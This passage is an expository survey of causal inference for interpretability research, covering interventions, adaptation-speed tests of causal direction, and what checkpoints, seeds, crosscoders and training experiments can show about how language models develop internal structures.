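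$$X=\sqrt{0.8}\,L+\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=\sqrt{0.8}\,L+\varepsilon_2,$$

where the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 0.2. All three models give normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8. These numbers fix the joint distribution completely, so no amount of observation can separate the models. Interventions can:

| | Forward | Reverse | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
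| Mean of $Y$ when we observe $X=2$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of $Y$ when we set $X$ to 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of $X$ when we set $Y$ to 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

If the forward model is true, setting $X$ moves the mean of $Y$ away from 0, which identifies that model. If the mean stays at 0, setting $Y$ then distinguishes the reverse model from the common-cause model.

The size of the response also shows how much of the observed slope is causal. Suppose setting $X$ to 2 moved the mean of $Y$ only to 1.0, and setting $Y$ did not move $X$ at all. Then $X$ would affect $Y$ with a slope of 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 of the observed slope would have to come from a hidden common cause.

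### How many experiments it takes

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) calculates how many experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph of $N$ variables. In each experiment, the researcher randomises some of the variables, or none, and observes the rest. The results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in how cases enter the sample. They also assume that the researcher learns without sampling error which variables are independent in each experiment, and that the graph is faithful, meaning that every independence follows from the arrows rather than from a numerical coincidence.

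What an experiment tells us about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it randomises:

- If it randomises only $X$, and $Y$ depends on $X$ whatever else we hold fixed, then $X$ directly causes $Y$. Otherwise, either $Y$ directly causes $X$ or there is no arrow between them.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether there is an arrow, but not necessarily which way the arrow points.
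- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair.

To determine how two variables are causally related in the worst case, we therefore have to randomise one alone and then either randomise the other alone or observe both. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough for any graph with $N > 2$ variables, and some graphs require that many. With fewer experiments, at least two variables are never randomised, and the direction of an arrow between them could remain unknown.

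Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed to $\log_2 N+1$, rounded down. With eight variables, we can label them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides any arrows into it. The researcher can find these with a fourth experiment that randomises nothing. The total is four experiments instead of seven, and for 1,000 variables it is 10 instead of 999.

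There is also an intermediate case. If no experiment can randomise more than $k$ variables, with $k$ below $N/2$, the number is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k}-1\right)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k .$$

With 16 variables, this comes to seven experiments if at most four variables can be randomised at a time, 15 if only one can be, and five if there is no limit.

For two variables, the formula gives two experiments, and one of them can be passive observation. In the worked example, we had to set both $X$ and $Y$ because we could not rule out a common cause. If we could have, observing the correlation and then setting $X$ would have been enough. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, when there may be hidden common causes, $N$ experiments that each set one variable always suffice, as do $2\log_2 N$ experiments that each set many variables at once.

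### Hard and soft interventions

All these experiments use hard interventions, which set a variable independently of its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes, or adds another influence, but leaves the usual causes in place. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) illustrates the difference with a drug trial and an income supplement. In the trial, a coin toss alone decides who gets the drug. A supplement of $10,000 a year raises a person's income, but the income still depends on education and family background. In the product of probabilities, a hard intervention $I$ replaces $P(x\mid\text{parents})$ with $P(x\mid I)$, and a soft one replaces it with $P(x\mid\text{parents},I)$.

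Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible or acceptable. Assigning people their whole income at random would be very expensive, and it would be unethical to leave some without enough to live on. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can set a mental state independently of its other causes. We can get a person to believe something, but the belief will still depend on what they believed before.

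Hard interventions also destroy information. If we randomise people's incomes, we can no longer see whether education affects income, because randomisation removes any such effect. A soft intervention preserves that link and can let us infer its direction. Suppose a lottery decides who receives an income supplement. Receiving the supplement is independent of education, but among people with the same total income, those who received it will tend to have less education. This pattern indicates a v-structure, in which education and the supplement both affect income.

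Because soft interventions leave the arrows in place, researchers can make many at once without one hiding the results of another. Eberhardt and Scheines show that a single experiment with independent soft interventions on $N-1$ of the $N$ variables is enough to find the whole graph. If each experiment can include only one soft intervention, it takes $N-1$ experiments.

The single experiment needs more tests of conditional independence, with more variables held fixed in each, and therefore more data. It also loses the main advantage of randomised trials, which is that they break the link between the treatment and any hidden common cause. If pairs of variables may have hidden common causes, some graphs with three variables look the same under soft interventions on all three.

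Soft interventions can still work in simpler cases with hidden common causes. In the worked example, adding 1 to $X$ in a randomly chosen half of cases raises the mean of $Y$ in that half by 0.8 in the forward model and doesn't change it in the other two. $X$ and $Y$ remain correlated in all three models, so we have to compare the two halves rather than cases with high and low $X$.

Soft interventions can also occur naturally. In the flagpole example, Woodward treats the sun's angle as a soft intervention on the shadow, because it changes the shadow over the day without changing the pole.

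### Changes with an unknown target

Sometimes we know that something changed but not which variable the change acted on. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) gives an example in which an intervention lets us identify the graph, but only if we know its target.

In the two-variable example, suppose the mean of $X$ rises from 0 to 2 and the mean of $Y$ from 0 to 1.6, while the variances and covariance stay the same. The forward model can explain this with one change, an increase of 2 in $X$ that raised $Y$ by 1.6. The reverse model needs two changes, an increase of 1.6 in $Y$, which raised $X$ by only $0.8\times 1.6=1.28$, and a separate increase of 0.72 in $X$. If we knew that someone had acted on $X$ alone, these shifts would rule out the reverse model. Without that knowledge, both models fit, and we can prefer the forward model only if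 we assume that few things changed.

Some algorithms build in this assumption. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) scores each combination of a graph and a list of targets. The score rises with how well the combination fits the data and falls with each extra arrow or target. To recover the graph and the targets together, the method needs at least one dataset known to be purely observational. *SCOUT* (2026) addresses soft interventions with unknown targets in systems with feedback.

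### Where the inference fails

**Hidden common causes.** Older schoolchildren have bigger feet and read better. Suppose a researcher with no record of age sees that shoe size goes with reading skill. She gives randomly chosen children bigger shoes, and their reading does not improve. If she assumes there are no hidden common causes, she has to conclude that reading makes feet grow. Her experiment was sound, but age produced the correlation she combined it with. She could expose the mistake by teaching a random half of the children to read better and then measuring their feet.

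**Cancelling paths.** Walking burns energy but also makes people hungry. If a daily walk burns 300 calories and leads people to eat 300 more, randomly assigning people to walk will show no effect on their weight, although walking affects it by two routes. In a linear system, if $X$ affects $Z$ directly with strength $c$ and affects $Y$ with strength $a$, and $Y$ affects $Z$ with strength $b$, the total effect of $X$ on $Z$ is $c+ab$, which is zero when $c=-ab$. The experimenter can find the two paths by also fixing what people eat.

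Cancellation violates the assumption of faithfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that, in linear systems, exact cancellation has probability zero if we draw the causal strengths from a continuous range. That is less reassuring for systems designed to cancel disturbances. In a house with a good thermostat, the weather may have almost no visible effect on the indoor temperature, because the heating makes up for it.

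A fat-handed intervention changes other causes of the outcome besides its target. To test whether light helps a houseplant, someone might move it to a sunny windowsill, where it is also warmer. If the plant grows faster, either the light or the warmth may be responsible. Choosing at random which plants to move does not separate the two effects, because every plant that gets more light also gets more warmth. A better experiment would use a lamp that gives off little heat. Moving the plant violates Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through its target. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude such cases from their results because their counts assume that interventions on different variables are independent.

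**Overdetermination.** An outcome is overdetermined if several causes are present and each would be sufficient on its own, so that removing one changes nothing. A door with both a lock and a bolt stays shut if we undo only one of them. Someone who tests each separately might conclude that neither keeps the door shut, but undoing both opens it. On the usual reading of a causal graph, $X$ is a parent of $Y$ if changing $X$ changes $Y$ for at least one setting of the other variables. The lock meets this definition because it makes a difference when the bolt is undone, but an experiment that never undoes the bolt cannot show this. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten such fastenings have 1,024 possible settings. Both fat-handed interventions and overdetermination cause trouble when researchers disable parts of a neural network.

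Choosing a different experiment may not fix every failure to detect a cause. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt constructs a causal relation that no intervention of the usual kind can reveal. He considers ways of changing the interventionist standard to include it and finds that each loses something that made the interventionist account attractive.

### Relearning speed as evidence of direction

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a way to infer causal direction from a change without knowing what it targeted. They train one model that assumes $A\to B$ and another that assumes $B\to A$, let both adapt to data from after the change, and choose the direction assumed by the model that adapts faster. The correct model should adapt faster for the same reason as in the two-variable example, where it needed one change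 and the reversed model needed two.

Their illustration is rain and umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a person carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then the climate changes, and it rains on 60% of days. A model that stores the probability of rain and the probability of an umbrella given the weather has to update one number. A model that works in the opposite direction has to update all three of its numbers:

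| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an umbrella | 26% | 58% |
| Probability of rain, given an umbrella | 69% | 93% |
| Probability of rain, given no umbrella | 3% | 14% |

If $A$ and $B$ can each take $N$ values, a table for $P(A)$ has $N-1$ free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A table for $P(B\mid A)$ has $N$ rows of $N-1$ parameters each. If only $P(A)$ changes, the correct model has to relearn $N-1$ parameters. The reversed model has to relearn

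$$(N-1)+N(N-1)=N^2-1 .$$

For $N=10$, that is 9 parameters against 99. Bengio and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times, always changing the distribution of the cause. The correct model typically adapted faster, and the gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data the two models became equally good, so the evidence about direction comes from early in relearning.

To turn this into a learning method, they assign a probability $\sigma(\gamma)$ to $A\to B$, where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. After each change they compute

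$$\mathcal R=-\log\big[\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathcal L_{A\to B}+(1-\sigma(\gamma))\,\mathcal L_{B\to A}\big],$$

where each $\mathcal L$ measures how well a model predicted the new data while it adapted. Adjusting $\gamma$ to reduce $\mathcal R$ shifts probability towards the model that adapted better. The method doesn't have to be told what changed. Bengio and colleagues noted, though, that the advantage would be smaller if the change had been to $P(B\mid A)$.

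Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, tested whether the correct model really is faster. They point out that counting parameters is not a proof, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent do not depend on how many parameters have to change. What matters in those guarantees is the squared distance $\delta$ between the parameters before the change and the best parameters after it. The bound on the expected error after $T$ steps is

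$$\frac{\delta/c+cB^2}{2\sqrt T},$$

where $c$ sets the step size and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. $B$ is the same for both models, so for a given $c$ the bounds differ only in $\delta$. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee faster learning, but in their experiments distance and speed did go together.

For interventions on the cause, the analysis supports the proposal. If both variables have $K$ possible values, the reversed model's squared distance is at least $K$ times that of the correct model. The umbrella example shows why. When rain goes from 20% to 60% of days, its odds rise sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. The odds of rain given an umbrella and given no umbrella also rise sixfold. Le Priol and colleagues measure distance on a logarithmic scale, where a sixfold rise is the same distance wherever it starts. The correct model has to change by this distance only once, while the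 reversed model has to do so for each value of the effect and also update the probability of an umbrella.

Interventions on the effect give no such guarantee. Suppose someone hands out umbrellas by a lottery that ignores the weather. In squared log-odds, which is proportional to the measure in the analysis, the distances for the umbrella example are:

| Change | Correct model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
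| Rain goes from 20% to 60% of days | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Umbrellas go to 50% of people, whatever the weather | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Umbrellas go to 99% of people, whatever the weather | 51.9 | 41.5 |

With a 99% giveaway, the reversed model starts closer to its target. In general, the correct model has the advantage only if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain distance of a point that depends on the old probabilities. If the two variables were originally independent, that distance is zero and the reversed model is always closer, because it only has to update $P(Y)$, while the model for $X\to Y$ has to update a separate row of $P(Y\mid X)$ for every value of $X$. Strictly, neither variable causes the other in that case, but the same problem arises if the influence is weak enough. The method was supposed to work without knowing which variable the change acted on, but speed is good evidence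 of direction only if we have reason to think it acted on the cause.

In simulations with 20-valued variables, Le Priol and colleagues first followed Bengio and colleagues in drawing the cause's distribution and each row of $P(Y\mid X)$ uniformly from all possible distributions. The correct model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. Averaged over equal numbers of both, the correct model was still faster. However, this sampling method makes the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so an observer can infer the causal direction without any intervention. With ten-valued variables, guessing that the more evenly distributed variable is the effect is wrong about once in a thousand cases.

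When they drew the probabilities in a way that removed this clue, the correct model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause and none after interventions on the effect. The average over both kinds of intervention then did not reveal the causal direction, because the errors after interventions on the effect were about ten times larger and dominated the average. With normal variables, the correct model was slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two were equally fast after interventions on the effect.

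Later work has found modest advantages for causal models in other settings. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted slightly faster than other modular models. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, to the cause and the effect. When only the distribution of that attribute changes, the cause-to-effect and effect-to-cause models adapt equally fast because both store it the same way.

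## Evidence from comparing checkpoints, seeds and untrained models

Researchers can learn something about training by comparing checkpoints of one run, runs with different seeds, or a trained model and an untrained one. These comparisons use existing models, so they take much less compute than a new training run, but researchers don't vary the suspected cause themselves.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argued for looking at checkpoints in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She recounts that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. Only the evolutionary history of cuckoos reveals that the bird is being tricked. Saphra thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they explain the parts of a finished model without looking at how those parts arose. A structure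 may be vestigial, it may have mattered only because another structure could not form without it, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function.

In her own research, for example, her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the space of possible weights. But one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would later have joined the other, and the final models alone could not show which explanation was right. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

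Saphra therefore recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. She doesn't think this is enough to establish causes: "Causal claims require interventions!" She adds that conclusions from watching training may need experimental confirmation.

### What temporal order can establish

Suppose structure A first appears at step 1,000 of a training run and structure B at step 5,000. If causes come before their effects, B did not produce A. A may have helped to produce B, but a shared cause could have produced both in sequence, or the two may be unrelated. Shared causes are widespread in training, because the same updates change the whole network and models tend to learn frequent, simple patterns first. A model might learn that "the" often follows "of" long before it learns to close brackets, just because the first pattern is more frequent.

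B may still have helped produce A, because "first appears" usually means that a measurement first crossed a threshold, and B may have been present below its threshold all along. B may also explain why A persists or fades after step 5,000.

Measuring how strongly A and B correlate across checkpoints adds little. If one structure is present from the fourth of ten checkpoints onwards and an unrelated one from the fifth, scoring each as 0 when absent and 1 when present gives a correlation of 0.8. Almost any two structures that appear once and stay will correlate, because ten checkpoints from one run are not ten independent observations.

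### Induction heads at ten checkpoints

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) traced when these heads arise in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Xu planned to use ten checkpoints per model but sampled only eight for OLMoE.

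At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each contained a pair AB and ended with a second A, so an induction head should attend to B. A head's induction selectivity is its attention to B divided by a baseline for other positions, and a head with a selectivity of at least 50 counts as an induction head. Xu also measured how varied each head's outputs were. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs at the second A, the participation ratio is

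$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

If the outputs all lie along one direction, this ratio is 1, and if they spread evenly over $k$ directions, it is $k$. In Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose well before the selectivity did:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
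| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu reports the same order for all ten induction heads sampled from the final models, with the participation ratio leading by one or two checkpoints.

For the head in the table, the ratio clearly rose before the selectivity did, but how long before is uncertain. The ratio jumped somewhere between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the selectivity passed 50 somewhere between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. Xu describes this as roughly a twelvefold lead in tokens, but it could be anything from twofold to 47-fold. Where the lead is only one checkpoint, the two changes could have happened almost together. Using a selectivity threshold of 3 instead of 50 would cut the lead for the head in the table from two checkpoints to one. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens,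 so we cannot see what preceded the earliest of them.

More closely spaced checkpoints would date the changes better but would not show that one caused the other. An induction head's output has to vary with the token it copies, so a higher participation ratio may be part of becoming an induction head. The ratio also rises in heads that take on other roles. For example, it rises two to four checkpoints before a head becomes an attention sink, which puts much of its attention on the first token whatever the text. The rise is therefore better evidence that a head has begun to specialise than that it will do induction.

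Xu also found that many early induction heads did not last. Of all the heads that passed the test either when the first ones appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. The selectivities of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Someone who traced back only the final model's induction heads would have missed both.

Selectivity alone did not show whether a head still had a function. Disabling the three Pythia heads whose selectivity faded lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points soon after they formed, but did not lower it at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks. Of the two OLMoE heads that lost selectivity, one had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step in induction. Disabling that head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points,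 when intact models scored only about 4 or 5%.

All this comes from one run per model, and Xu expects other runs to lose and gain different heads. Such work is easier to repeat on small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints to see whether heads that help the model tell word senses apart arise at similar times and places.

### Class-selective neurons

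The neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of picture have a longer history. A common measure of their selectivity is

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. It runs from 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

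Ablation studies gave conflicting answers about whether these neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation couldn't settle the question, because it cannot show whether a network had to learn selectivity in the first place and because other neurons may duplicate the one removed. They instead changed what the network was trained to minimise:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

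where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. With less selectivity, one network became over 2% more accurate. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 at no cost and by a factor of 20 for a change of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

Why do networks learn selective neurons if they do as well or better without them? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an answer by tracking selectivity as they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Ablating selective neurons in the early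 and middle layers did more damage near the start of training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than ablating random neurons.

So far, this is only evidence about timing. Ranadive and colleagues then applied a large penalty ($\alpha=-20$) to selectivity in the early and middle layers. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was much lower throughout. When it began after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as with no penalty. They concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are vestigial, meaning they are useful in the first epoch and mostly unnecessary after it.

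Differences in penalty strength explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of experiments about whether suppressing selectivity from the start does harm. In Ranadive and colleagues' tests, a penalty of $\alpha=-1$ from the start made little difference, but one of $-5$ lowered accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos had also seen serious harm from penalties beyond a certain limit, which fell between $-1$ and $-5$ depending on the network. Their improvements therefore came from milder penalties. Networks seem to tolerate a small reduction in selectivity at any point in training, but a large one only after the first epoch.

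It is less certain that early selectivity itself causes the benefit. A large penalty at the start of training may be a fat-handed intervention, since it affects the same weights the network is using to learn everything else. Ranadive and colleagues found that both raising and lowering early selectivity made the network predict some classes too often for a few epochs. They suggest that an almost untrained network behaves nearly linearly, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together, but they leave open how this helps later learning.

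### Untrained models as a baseline

If a property of a trained model also appears in a checkpoint from before the first training step, training was not needed to produce it. Heap and colleagues made this comparison for the scores of sparse-autoencoder features.

The comparison used several kinds of random network. One was Pythia with its actual initial weights. Another had every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third was made the same way but kept the trained input and output token vectors. As a control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated. The control scored close to chance, while in the larger models the random networks scored much like the trained one. High scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent input than on trained weights.

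So a good score does not show that training produced the features, but the result also doesn't show that trained models' features are artifacts. Two networks can score equally well with different features, and a random network still processes its input. Most concepts are rare in any given text, and random layers may preserve or even add to this sparse structure. The autoencoder's features would then reflect something real that training did not produce.

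The result also depends on the model and the data. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work that found clear differences for one-layer language models and for models trained on chess. Researchers therefore need to run the baseline separately for each case.

The choice of baseline also matters. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the true initial network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserves the overall size of the trained weights. If so, these networks retain a product of training, and comparing them with the trained model misses part of training's effect.

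### Following features with crosscoders

Comparing features across checkpoints is difficult if each checkpoint has its own sparse autoencoder, because two autoencoders can find different features even in the same model. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several models at once. For an input $x$, feature $j$ has an activity $f_j(x)$ that all the models share, but each model $m$ has its own vector $d_j^m$ for that feature. The crosscoder reconstructs the internal activity of model $m$ as

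$$\hat h^m(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^m+b^m,$$

where $b^m$ is a constant. Researchers take the length of $d_j^m$ as a measure of how strongly the feature is present in model $m$.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia. Some features existed before any training. They dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that depend on the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

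Ge and colleagues note that this order fits earlier evidence that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But they found that more complex features tended to peak later, with a moderate correlation of 0.31. Simple features might therefore come first even if complex ones did not depend on them.

All this relies on the vector lengths, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that they can mislead. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after the fine-tuning that made it a chat model. Earlier work had found features whose vector had zero length in the base model and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them. But a standard crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding a penalty for each one,

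$$f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

which can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the feature is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. Representing it there would improve the reconstruction by less than it would add to the penalty, so the crosscoder shrinks its base vector to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses other features to represent the base model's version of the concept. Suppose a concept has activity 1 and a vector of length 1 in both models. One shared feature, the correct description, adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only duplicate together also add 2, so the penalty is the same for both descriptions.

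To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a supposedly chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activity:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They did the same for the chat model and took the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A value near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both. They applied the test to the part of the base activity that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect decoupling, and separately to the part it had missed, to detect shrinkage. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

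Another design, BatchTopK, keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalise vector length. Most of its chat-only features passed. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Among the top 3,176 BatchTopK features, adding the half that looked most chat-specific by vector length closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half.

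Even a feature that passes these tests may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish features created by fine-tuning from existing features that have become active in different situations. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders also include vector lengths in their sparsity penalty, so shrinkage may be a concern there too, although they checked the lengths against simple classifiers trained on the model's activity.

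A later design sets aside part of the crosscoder for features that belong to only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used it to compare Qwen and Llama, language models from Alibaba and Meta. It found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The design guarantees that some features will count as exclusive, so further tests are needed to show that they are. Since the two models differ in both architecture and training, the comparison doesn't show which difference produced either feature.

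### Correlations across seeds

Separate training runs are independent observations, unlike checkpoints from a single run. They are most useful when their results differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test pairs, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

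Researchers usually average over such differences, which, as Biderman and colleagues point out, treats them as noise. Saphra uses them as evidence. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she argues that if a structure and a behaviour go together across many random initialisations, with everything else controlled, they are probably linked.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), including Saphra, tested how far such a link holds. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets, varying the seeds and settings such as the number of layers. A model could succeed on the training data either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Its answers on strings such as ")(" then showed which rule it had learned, because these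 strings pass the first test and fail the second.

Some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting rule was broken. These models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, and the presence of the heads helped predict this even after controlling for training settings. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, some types turned out to have been suppressing the nesting rule. In a second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, the attention pattern again predicted which rule a model followed, but ablation left the behaviour unchanged.

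The seed is random, but varying it is not a clean intervention on the attention heads. It affects the whole run, so it can influence behaviour by routes that bypass the heads, which violates Woodward's second condition. A run that starts to represent nesting early might develop both the heads and the rule as a result. The heads would then be useful for predicting the rule without being part of the mechanism behind it.

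The same models may also contain a vestigial feature that still affects their behavior. Some one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one, though they did not use this shortcut on familiar strings. Other one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of using the shortcut before they settled on counting. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on the kind of data the models had seen. Ablating such a feature and testing the model only on familiar data could wrongly suggest that the feature no longer has any effect.

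Differences between seeds can also come from noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that image classifiers averaged 94.42% accuracy, while some seeds exceeded 95%. After long training, seeds that did well on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half, so it would be pointless to look for internal structure behind such lucky scores. McCoy and colleagues' spread of 66 points is far too wide to be this kind of noise.

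How much runs differ also depends on when in training they are compared. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed between language models with different seeds throughout training. After a brief initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster. Rare words and content words, such as nouns, converged less reliably than frequent words and function words, such as "the". A correlation across seeds at one checkpoint may therefore be weaker or absent at another, even if the structure plays the same role at both.

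## Experiments that change the training

In a training experiment, researchers change one element of training in some runs and keep the rest of the procedure the same, whereas in a comparison of seeds they leave the suspected cause to vary by chance. The element can be the data, their order, the objective, the reward, a whole training stage, or a structure that forms inside the model. If the two groups of runs differ by more than seeds alone would produce, the change had an effect.

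In an experiment cited by Biderman and colleagues, Qin and colleagues trained models on text of varying syntactic complexity. The composition of the text determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. This might be because it was simpler or because the networks learned it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated across ten seeds, so learning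 order seems to explain only part of the gap. The reversal was incomplete, though, because a simple classifier could already read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

How many seeds an experiment needs depends on how much runs vary. If the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds in each group, and there are $n$ runs per group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is

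$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs that share a seed, and is zero if the groups use unrelated seeds. Suppose scores in the invented medical example vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Three unrelated runs per group give a standard error of 3.3 points, so a 5-point advantage for the medical data could easily be luck. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 32 runs per group. Shared seeds with a correlation of 0.75 would halve the error, but a change early in training alters every later gradient, so runs with the same seed may soon have little in common.

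### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment on grammar that Biderman and colleagues describe. Few researchers had intervened on a structure during training before then. The experiment used BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. If the hidden word is "nests", useful clues might be its syntactic neighbours, such as the verb "builds", which takes it as an object, and the adjective "ugly", which describes it. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in linking words to neighbours of a particular kind.

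To measure this, Chen and colleagues took the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention linked a word to the word it depends on. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

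In all three of their ordinary runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss. Grammatical ability began to rise soon afterwards. They dated each onset by finding where the curve $f$ of a measurement bent upwards most sharply:

$$\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

The jumps remained when they replaced the pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, so the scoring had not created them.

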